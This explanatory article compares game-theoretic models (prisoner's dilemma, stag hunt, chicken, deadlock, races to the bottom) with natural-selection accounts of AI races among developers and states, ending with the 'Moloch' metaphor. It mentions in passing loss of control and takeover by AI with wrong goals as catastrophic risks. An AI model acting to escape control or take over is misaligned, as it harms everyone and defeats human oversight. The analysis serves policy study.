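# Multipolar traps and natural selection as accounts of AI races

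## An AI race described in two ways

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states, here called *developers*, hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and each has reason to take fewer precautions than it would without rivals. Researchers explain such races in two main ways. One explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and holds that developers make choices that together produce a bad result. The other comes from evolutionary biology and holds that careful developers, or careful AI systems, lose ground to careless ones regardless of what anyone intends. A textbook chapter, AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, presents both, though it applies game theory mainly to developers and nations that pursue their own interests, and the evolutionary idea mainly to AI systems as they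 spread through society.

Several AI developers have come close to saying that they would each slow down if the others did. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow or pause its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It set this condition because whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead. Some months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a panel moderator had suggested to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he could "just slow down". Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. In July 1,171 employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under pressure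 not to slow alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of four large AI companies had endorsed a slower pace by September.

In the first description of that situation, the leaders of developer A reason that if developer B slows down, A would take the lead by not slowing, and if B does not slow down, A would fall behind by slowing. So A keeps going. B's leaders reason the same way about A. Neither side needs to be reckless or ill-informed for this to happen. Each has picked the better of its two options, and the result is a race that both would have preferred to avoid.

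In the second description, the leaders never think about their rivals. A dozen developers start out, some testing each new system for months and others for a week. The quick ones release earlier, win customers and investment, and use the money to buy more computing power and train the next system sooner. The careful ones grow more slowly, and one or two sell their businesses. New companies copy the methods of those doing well. After some years most of the industry tests for a week, although no developer decided to become less careful and every founder may have wanted a slower pace.

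The two accounts look much alike from outside because both end with an industry that has little caution. In a multipolar trap, a fixed set of developers all settle on the same conduct because of what each expects the others to do. Under natural selection, each developer may keep the same habits permanently, but the less cautious developers come to make up more of the industry.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

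In game theory, a *game* consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how good the player considers an outcome. A developer's payoff may combine profit, prestige, national security and the fear of a catastrophe.

Two developers, A and B, each choose either *Safe*, which means taking precautions and going slower, or *Unsafe*, which means skipping them and going faster. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

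| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A plays Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have customary letters. T, the temptation, is the 5 that a developer gets for being Unsafe against a Safe rival. R, the reward, is the 3 that each gets when both are Safe. P, the punishment, is the 1 that each gets when both are Unsafe. S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 that a developer gets for being Safe against an Unsafe rival. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. For most purposes only their order matters, and any game with the order T > R > P > S is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

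If B plays Safe, A gets 5 from Unsafe and 3 from Safe. If B plays Unsafe, A gets 1 from Unsafe and 0 from Safe. Unsafe gives A more in either case, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, the better choice whatever the other player does. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for B. Both therefore play Unsafe and end in the bottom right-hand cell with 1 each.

Mutual Unsafe is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines as a choice of strategy by each player such that none can gain by changing only their own. From mutual Safe, either developer gains 2 by switching to Unsafe. From either mixed cell, the Safe developer gains 1 by switching. From mutual Unsafe, a developer that switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

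Yet both developers would do better with mutual Safe, which gives them 3 each. Their combined payoff is also highest there, at 6, compared with 5 in the mixed cells and 2 at the equilibrium, so they could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Economists call an outcome like mutual Unsafe *Pareto inefficient* because some other outcome would improve things for at least one player and harm no one. AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* uses this property to explain why an AI race might persist, or even get worse, when all parties agree that it brings a high risk of catastrophe. The payoffs already reflect such agreement, since both developers know that mutual Safe would give them each 3 rather than 1, but knowing this does not change what either should do.

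A bare promise doesn't change the payoffs. If A believes B's promise to play Safe, A can expect 5 from playing Unsafe. This is why the word "verifiably" matters so much in Anthropic's offer. The table has only two strategies, Safe and Unsafe. If both developers could also choose to play Safe on the condition that they can see the other doing the same, they would be in a different game. It is doubtful that they could, because Anthropic itself points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the incentive to defect secretly is enormous.

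Sources disagree about whether real developers face this order of payoffs. A July 2026 Axios news report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, treats the race as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disagrees. The 5-3-1-0 table is useful in either case because readers can change a payoff and see what follows.

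### Variation, heredity and fitness

The vocabulary for the second description comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. In plain words, with developers as the example:

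1. **Variation.** The members of a population differ in their make-up or behaviour. Some developers test for months and others for a week.
2. **Differential fitness.** Members that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. Developers that test for a week grow faster, or fail less often, or find more imitators.
3. **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness. Whatever made a developer grow quickly is still there in its successors.

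While all three hold, the population will change. If one of them fails, selection stops.

The conditions are very general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons. The conditions could therefore apply to companies, which have no genes. A developer's "offspring" might be a firm started by its former employees, a rival that adopts its methods, or the same company a year later with the same habits. An AI system's offspring might be the next model, which engineers train with much of the same code and data.

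Natural selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but if one divides faster, its share of the total rises. In the game above, by contrast, every payoff depends on what the rival does. Under selection, careful developers could grow every year and still shrink as a share of a booming industry, without any rival acting against them.

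A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin described laboratory experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Whether carelessness is an advantage likewise depends on the environment. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay in the general magazine Quillette, argues that selection among AI systems does not by itself imply that they will become selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures. The point is sound, so an evolutionary account of AI races needs to show both that selection is at work and that it works against caution.

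Selection can produce a result that is bad for everything involved. Lewontin noted that in a tumour, some cells escape the normal controls on growth, multiply fast and crowd out their neighbours. They do this without weighing up options, and if they keep spreading, the body dies and they die with it. Lewontin also described treatment in terms of selection, with radiation and chemotherapy lowering the relative fitness of the dividing cells.

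Anyone who describes an AI race as natural selection has to specify the population. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Game Theory* allows for evolutionary pressures on both AI developers and AI systems, and selection could work in opposite directions in these two populations. Lewontin gave a biological example, the "red" mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. The mutant particles displace normal ones inside a cell, but moulds that contain only mutant particles die, so selection among moulds works against the particles that selection within the cell favours. Similarly, a careless kind of AI system could spread quickly inside companies while the companies that relied on it failed. Lewontin was also wary of how readily biologists accepted selection on units other than the individual organism, for which there was plenty of theory but almost no direct evidence in 1970. A claim about selection among companies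 or software also needs its own evidence, because evidence from biology cannot establish it.

The numbers in the 5-3-1-0 table can also stand for how many copies a developer leaves, whether imitators, spin-offs, or units of its own growth. Suppose a large population is half Safe and half Unsafe, and its members meet in random pairs. A Safe developer meets another Safe one half the time and gets 3, and otherwise gets 0, for an average of 1.5. An Unsafe developer gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 3. The Unsafe half leaves twice as many copies, so in the next round only a third of the population is Safe, even though no developer in the example knew the payoffs. The population's average payoff also falls, from 2.25 to about 1.9. The general form of this calculation is the replicator equation, which ties the growth of a strategy's share to how far its payoff exceeds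 the population's average.

### How to compare the two accounts

Ordinary talk about races conflates the two accounts. Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could let the least cautious actors catch up can be read as a developer's reason for not slowing down, or as a forecast of who will make up the industry if the careful developers do slow down. Both versions of the example lead towards mutual Unsafe, so the existence of a race isn't evidence for one account over the other. Three tests can better distinguish them.

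Either account can be stretched to explain any outcome. If a developer races, someone can always say afterwards that its payoffs must have favoured racing, and if a practice spreads, that it must have been fitter. To avoid this, the payoffs or fitness must be estimated from something other than the behaviour they are meant to explain, such as revenue, market share or the risk estimates that developers write down beforehand. Once the payoffs are fixed, the multipolar trap account does rule out some behaviour. In the 5-3-1-0 game, played once, a developer that understands its payoffs and cares only about them will not stay Safe. The natural selection account rules out a drift towards carelessness through selection wherever one of Lewontin's conditions is missing: where all developers are equally careful, where careless ones grow no faster, or where habits neither last nor spread.

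The two accounts also differ in when they predict a race and when they predict restraint. For developers who choose, the outcome depends on the order of the four payoffs, what each expects the other to do, whether they will face each other again, and whether they can verify what the other is doing. For variants under selection, it depends on growth rates. A credible treaty that takes effect next year may change what a far-sighted developer does today. Selection cannot respond to the treaty in advance because it works only through differences in growth that already exist.

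The last and most practical test is what people can change under each account. Suppose an alarming accident persuades the leaders of both developers that a lead won by carelessness is worth only 2 to them, not 5. For developers who choose, this changes the game. Safe is now the best reply to Safe, because 3 is more than 2, and both can hold back as long as each expects the other to. But if customers and investors are not alarmed and still reward the careless developer at the old rate, its growth is still 5 and selection continues as before. Leaders who slow down out of fear just join the careful variant, which is losing ground. To help them, someone would have to change what customers and investors reward, and that could work even on developers whose leaders had never worried about safety.

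## Which game an AI race is

In the 5-3-1-0 game, cutting the payoff for a careless lead from 5 to 2 made mutual caution stable, with the other three payoffs unchanged. People who call an AI race a "coordination failure" or a "collective action problem" can therefore have quite different games in mind. These games differ in whether a trusted promise would stop the race or have no effect.

### Four payoff orders

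In each game below, two developers choose between the strategies Safe and Unsafe. As before, T is the temptation, R is the reward, P is the punishment and S is the sucker's payoff.

| Game | Payoff order | Example (T, R, P, S) | Best reply to Safe | Best reply to Unsafe | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
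| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Safe | Unsafe | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Unsafe | Safe | One Safe, one Unsafe |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both Unsafe |

An AI race between two developers is a prisoner's dilemma if each gains more from skipping precautions than it loses from the added danger, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither skipped them.

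In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. An AI race fits this pattern if each developer would rather have a safer world in which nobody leads than gain a lead by being careless, but does worst if it alone is careful. Each developer would then prefer to be careful if it expected the others to be. The game is also called the trust dilemma, because only doubt about the other player prevents cooperation.

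In *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither does, they crash. An AI race would be like this if having two careless developers were so dangerous that each would rather concede the lead than match the other's carelessness. Each would still prefer the other to give way, and so would have reason to look as committed as possible, perhaps by signing data centre contracts that it cannot cancel.

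In *Deadlock*, both developers prefer racing together to holding back together, perhaps because they think the danger is slight and the products are valuable. This isn't a failure of coordination, because they would gain nothing from agreeing to slow down, though people outside the game may still suffer. War can produce a similar situation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, describes the rapid growth of drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Dasdan does not claim that both armies would have preferred a mutual limit, because a limit might have favoured one of them.

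One industry may contain several of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

States that care mainly about relative capability fit the prisoner's dilemma most easily. If the United States and China speed up equally, neither gains on the other and both live with the extra danger. If one slows down alone, it falls behind. A state will race as long as falling behind is worse for it than the danger its own racing adds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of this argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote that a state months behind could stay behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be extremely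 unstable.

Companies may face a similar incentive when they deploy AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that because automation is getting cheaper much faster than human checking, it becomes rational for a company to deploy unverified systems, keeping the gains while society bears the hidden risk. This gives each company a reason to be Unsafe, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the companies themselves would also be better off when they all did the checking.

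*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, works out when the reasoning holds for states. In its model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The outcome is worth A to that country and B to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c* to the shared danger.

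Suppose the rival stays at baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which adds

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B)

to its expected payoff. It also brings on the cost *c*, which it would otherwise have avoided. Accelerating therefore pays if *g* is greater than *c*. Now suppose the rival is already accelerating. The country pays *c* whatever it does, and accelerating still adds *g*, so it should accelerate too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when *g* > *c* and a stag hunt when *g* < *c*.

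For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, then *g* is 2. If *c* is 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which makes it a stag hunt.

This division depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If we extend their calculation to that case, a country that breaks a mutual restraint must consider the danger that a lone racer creates, while a country that joins an existing race must consider only the extra danger it adds.

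| Danger from a lone racer | Extra danger when the rival joins | Resulting game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than *g* | Less than *g* | Prisoner's dilemma |
| More than *g* | Less than *g* | Stag hunt |
| Less than *g* | More than *g* | Chicken |
| More than *g* | More than *g* | Harmony: Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does |

Which game the race is depends on how much danger each careless developer adds, as well as on the total. It can be a stag hunt only if one careless developer creates most of the danger and a second adds only a little more. If two careless developers are exactly twice as dangerous as one, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or harmony, with no stag hunt in between. Deadlock never appears in this model because mutual racing gives no developer a benefit that mutual restraint doesn't.

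### When even the winner may lose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt. They start from what supporters of racing already assume, that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. If so, a rival will see an ASI project as a threat to its existence and may attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even a controlled system would give its controllers enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that understand these risks will prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will.

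The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but much weaker against a government that expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains. Such a government can doubt both the danger and the prize, and it could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

How much danger would it take? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* offers a simple calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it loses control with probability *q*, which costs everyone D. Otherwise the builder wins W and its rival loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. Written out, the payoffs are:

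- R = 0
- T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*D
- P = −*q*D
- S = −(1 − *q*)W − *q*D

P is greater than S unless *q* is 1, so Unsafe remains the best reply to Unsafe. But T drops below R once *q* exceeds W / (W + D), and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, *q* must exceed 50% for this to happen. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival, because a side considering breaking a trusted mutual pause isn't losing to anybody.

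The weak point of the calculation is W. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader might personally see fast development as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. That leader's threshold could be far above 10%. The calculation also sets the value of mutual restraint at zero, so it leaves out the benefits that people forgo while they wait.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a stag hunt by changing one payoff at a time. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and end with this table, in which A's payoff comes first:

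| | B does not race | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A does not race** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their case rests heavily on five catastrophic risks: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. A technical solution to the problem of AI's goals would remove only the takeover risk. For these reasons they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. But the order of the payoffs stays the same, so 4, 3, 1, 0 is still a prisoner's dilemma. Making mutual racing worse doesn't give either player more reason to hold back, as long as being the only one to hold back is worse still.

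Shared danger changes the game only if it reduces T as well. There is good reason to think it does, since a single careless developer could also lose control of its system. If the danger from a lone racer lowers everyone's payoff by *d*, T falls to 4 − *d*, and the original game becomes a stag hunt once *d* is greater than 1. But a developer with no close rival may take more care, so the danger it creates could be well below that of a full race.

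Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do lower T, from 4 to 3, but for a different reason. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, because a small lead may not be enough, spies may steal the leading model, and rivals may sabotage the project. T now equals R, so neither side gains by racing alone, and mutual restraint is a weak equilibrium.

The last change raises R from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks further. This step is the most doubtful. States that are still deciding whether to negotiate don't yet have joint safety research or enforceable rules, valuable as these may well be. Deterrence punishes the side that races, so it should lower T rather than raise R. The final table reasonably describes what states would face once a good agreement was working, but it shows little about how they would reach one.

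Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate all the payoffs from the same few quantities, which makes their model easier to test. A state either races, with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or "pauses" and takes maximum precautions. C is the cost of lost control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following:

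- Below about 1.6, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, both pause, whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The game can also be different when the states are unequal. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace. The leader then does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

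Two features of the model make restraint look easier than it would be. First, a state that pauses can still win, so the "moratorium" amounts to slow, risk-free development. Second, the outcome depends on the value leaders assign to C. As evidence that this value is rising, the paper cites expert statements, polls and government summits, mostly from 2023 and 2024, but polls of Americans are a poor guide to how officials in Washington or Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, supports the direction of the result, finding that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

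*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. Its model has a "suicide region", in which players race although they expect a net loss, because leading is less bad than following. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they don't change the payoffs. A stag hunt can also produce a race that both sides expect to lose from, because mutual Unsafe is one of its equilibria. But in a stag hunt, a pause that both sides trust can hold without any change in the payoffs. The warning about pauses therefore applies fully only if one side would still do better by racing while the other pauses.

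### Five conditions for a coordination failure

Most of these models have two players, while frontier AI has more. Dasdan gives five conditions for diagnosing a coordination failure among any number:

1. **Several independent players.** No single player can solve the problem. AI plainly meets this condition.
2. **A choice between restraint and advantage.** One player's pursuit of advantage harms the others. This fits AI if one ignores intermediate levels of caution.
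3. **Dominance.** Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. A developer that defects among restrained rivals may capture the market, Dasdan argues, and one that shows restraint among defectors may be finished.
4. **A worse result for everyone.** Every player prefers universal restraint to universal defection. Dasdan's reason is that a loss of control would harm winners and losers alike.
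5. **Difficult enforcement.** No authority stands above states, and developers can hide or disguise their work.

Under conditions 3 and 4, universal defection is the only equilibrium, and everyone would prefer universal restraint. With two identical players, these conditions give exactly the payoff ordering of the prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt fails condition 3, although it can end just as badly.

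The arguments for conditions 3 and 4 are in tension when applied to AI. Dasdan suggests that the danger could make the expected value of winning negative, so that even a likely winner would prefer restraint. But if the expected value is also negative for a developer that defects while everyone else holds back, that developer has no incentive to defect, and condition 3 fails. Both conditions can hold only if the total danger is large and each developer's own contribution to it is small. That is plausible for the tenth company to join a race, but much less so for the first to break a general pause. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Dasdan calls both conditions plausible for frontier AI but does not claim to have established them.

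### The security dilemma and the race to the bottom

States can also race without wanting to dominate anyone. In a *security dilemma*, one state arms to protect itself, others take this as a threat and arm in response, and all end up less secure. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis, who analysed the dilemma in 1978, treated it both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, in which a state would rather not arm if it expects the others to hold back. Abraham and colleagues add that the danger is greatest when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

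The same AI models, training methods and chips serve civilian and military purposes. Even if a government wants AI for medicine and for defending its networks, its rival would be right to worry about what else the system could do. The security dilemma is best understood as an explanation of why players come to expect Unsafe from each other. Good intentions do not remove the dilemma, because others cannot see them.

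The games so far have allowed only two levels of caution. In practice, a developer can test a little less, or publish a little less about its tests, which allows a *race to the bottom*. Suppose two developers can each test a new system for anything from 0 to 12 weeks. Whoever tests for less time releases first and earns 10 from sales, while the other earns nothing. If they tie, each earns 5. Each week of testing saves a developer 0.3 in accident losses.

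When both test for 12 weeks, each gets 8.6. If one cuts its testing to 11 weeks, it gets 13.3 and the other gets 3.6. The other's best reply is to cut to 10 weeks. They can keep undercutting each other until neither tests at all and each gets 5.

This race ends in the same place as a prisoner's dilemma but gets there gradually. In the static dilemma, Unsafe is the best choice from the start. Here a developer whose rival tests for 12 weeks would be foolish to drop testing altogether, because 11 weeks is enough to win. Each developer responds to the other's last cut with a small cut of its own. This gives outsiders time to notice, and requiring both developers to test for at least eight weeks would stop the cuts at eight. Roussel and colleagues credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with the first formal model of such a race in AI, in which safety varies continuously.

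### Whether talk of a race creates one

All these calculations use payoffs and probabilities as the players see them, so what people say about the race can affect it. In the final table of *Against racing to AGI*, if A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* to A and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*. A should therefore hold back if *p* is above one third. Anyone who convinces A that B is almost certain to race will make A race too, even if B would have held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, convincing A of this would change nothing, because A would race anyway.

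Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the rhetoric and risks of an AI race in 2018. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. He also argued that the race narrative creates mistrust between countries that need to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly observes that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a superintelligence race.

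Such talk can change the payoffs as well as the expectations. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates who present AI as a route to lasting military superiority give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. A government that believes this claim will see being the only one to hold back as a worse outcome than before.

But some of the rivalry is real. Companies compete for customers and staff whether or not anyone calls it a race. In 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, an example that Roussel and colleagues take from critics of a moratorium. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin pushed Google's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

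Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. This evidence is mostly about governments, and the objection is most convincing when applied to them. Two states with little direct evidence of each other's plans can easily talk themselves into a race. Rival companies see each other's products every few weeks, so a race between them depends less on what they imagine about each other.

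### What evidence would tell the games apart

Offers to slow down if others do are weak evidence of which game an AI race is. In all four games, a developer gains when its rival slows down, so it has reason to say whatever might get the rival to do so. An offer like Anthropic's could come from a player in a stag hunt who means it, or from a player in a prisoner's dilemma who would later be tempted to break it.

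A developer's behaviour once it believes its rivals have stopped would be more informative. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it carries on, while in a stag hunt it stops too. The evidence is clearest if only the belief has changed. If a government learned that a rival had cancelled a programme and then cut its own, although the prize and the danger had not changed, that would point strongly to a stag hunt. Repeated dealings make the test less reliable, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma may hold back for fear of later retaliation.

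Developers in deadlock would oppose a rule that bound all of them equally even if they trusted its enforcement, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would then want the rule. Opposition alone is weak evidence of deadlock, because a developer may doubt that the rule would bind its rivals. A sign of chicken would be a developer that becomes more careful because a rival has become reckless. Its caution would have to be losing it business, since otherwise the explanation could be that customers pay for safety.

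Researchers can also try to measure the payoffs. The gain from racing depends on how much time precautions take and on how much better it is to be first than second. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were a sign in early 2025 that other developers can gain a leader's capabilities. If followers usually catch up within months, being first is worth less and a prisoner's dilemma is less likely. The danger is harder to measure, because telling a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken apart requires separate estimates of the danger from one careless developer and the extra danger from a second. The expert surveys behind the 15% figure in Roussel and colleagues concern the dangers of advanced AI as a whole. The separate estimates may also differ from one developer to another, so a leader could be in a stag hunt while the company chasing it is not.

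## The multipolar trap and the "Moloch" metaphor

Popular writing about AI often calls prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and races to the bottom *multipolar traps*. A multipolar trap is a bad outcome that results from competition among several actors and that none of them can end alone. This definition does not specify how competition produces the outcome. The actors may all choose badly because of what they expect from one another, or the scrupulous ones may lose out until hardly any remain. The essay that popularized the term describes both processes as if they were one.

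### From Bostrom to Moloch

In international relations, a "multipolar" world is one with several great powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), which contrasts a multipolar outcome, where several powerful agents compete, with a *singleton*, a single decision-maker strong enough to stop the competition. Bostrom had already considered such competition in evolutionary terms. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which unchecked evolution gradually eliminates the kinds of beings that people care about, and argues that preventing this might take a globally coordinated policy.

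In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander personified the multipolar trap as Moloch, an ancient god. According to legend, Moloch's worshippers burned their children in exchange for victory in war. Alexander had been reading *Superintelligence* and a poem by Allen Ginsberg that blames Moloch for the miseries of modern life. He uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He doesn't believe such an agent exists, but says that imagining one makes it easier to see that nobody is in charge.

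The name caught on. Within a week Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, wrote in *Moloch* (2014) that the institute might do some research on the idea. Liv Boeree later explained Moloch on the podcast Clearer Thinking as bad incentives in a game, and gave the arms race as the classic example. In 2025 the linguistics blog Language Log, in *Moloch's bargain*, traced the title of a new AI paper by El and Zou to Ginsberg and Alexander.

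The wiki entry *Moloch* on the online forum LessWrong defines Moloch as a bad Nash equilibrium. It illustrates this with a passage from Alexander in which those who refuse to compete "die out", although a Nash equilibrium doesn't require anyone to die out.

### Choosing badly and being replaced

Alexander begins with an imaginary country, an idea he credits to Bostrom. Everyone there must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate this but obey because they expect the others to. As in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, only these expectations sustain the system, since the citizens are not competing for anything. It would end if they all came to expect everyone else to stop.

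Fourteen examples follow. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the bad outcome also results entirely from people's choices and neither player is eliminated.

The fish farmers play a larger version of the same game. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profit. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. If one owner then switches off the filter, that farm earns $999 and the others earn $699 each.

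When *m* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *m* dollars and each of the others earns 700 − *m*. An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, a gain of $299 whatever the others do. But when all thousand owners do this, each earns nothing, compared with $700 when all the filters are on. The farmers in the story switch off their filters to copy a neighbour they see getting rich, though all of them keep their farms.

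The owner of a clothing workshop is a less clear case. The owner would like to pay better wages, but would then have to raise prices, lose customers to cheaper rivals and go bankrupt. If the owner foresees this and keeps wages low, the owner is acting out of fear of being replaced. If the owner pays well and does go bankrupt, selection has removed a generous employer. Average wages end up lower in both cases, but different people are left in the industry. An owner who kept wages low out of fear would still welcome a rule that made every workshop pay more, while the owners who remain after the generous ones go bankrupt may never have wanted to pay more.

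In the rat example, art declines almost entirely because rats who don't make it replace those who do. A few rats reach an island full of food, and many of their descendants spend their time on art. The population grows to ten thousand, the most the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to look for food full time, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. If the artists leave 5% fewer surviving young than the scavengers, they will fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 180 generations, even if no other rat gives up art.

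Cancer, which Lewontin also used as an example, involves no choice. Cells that could foresee the result and wanted to live would have good reason not to turn cancerous, but selection among cells produces cancer anyway. Alexander adds that the immune system restrains this tendency, so something other than an agreement among the competitors counters the trap.

Other readers have split the list in a similar way. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts with comments, classifies overfishing as a prisoner's dilemma and population traps, such as the one involving rats, as races to the bottom.

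### Wilberg's evolutionary reading

Wilberg (2025) argues in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* that the replacement examples are the core of Alexander's essay. Alexander's summaries of the examples support this reading. He writes that once one competitor gains an edge by giving up a shared value, the rest must do the same "or be outcompeted and replaced". Later he writes of the chance to make such a trade: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don’t take it die out." The process continues until competitors have nothing left to trade away.

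Wilberg points out that a prisoner's dilemma played once has none of these features. Neither prisoner discovers a new way to compete. A prisoner who cooperates gets a longer sentence but does not die out. Things do not get steadily worse, because each player chooses only once.

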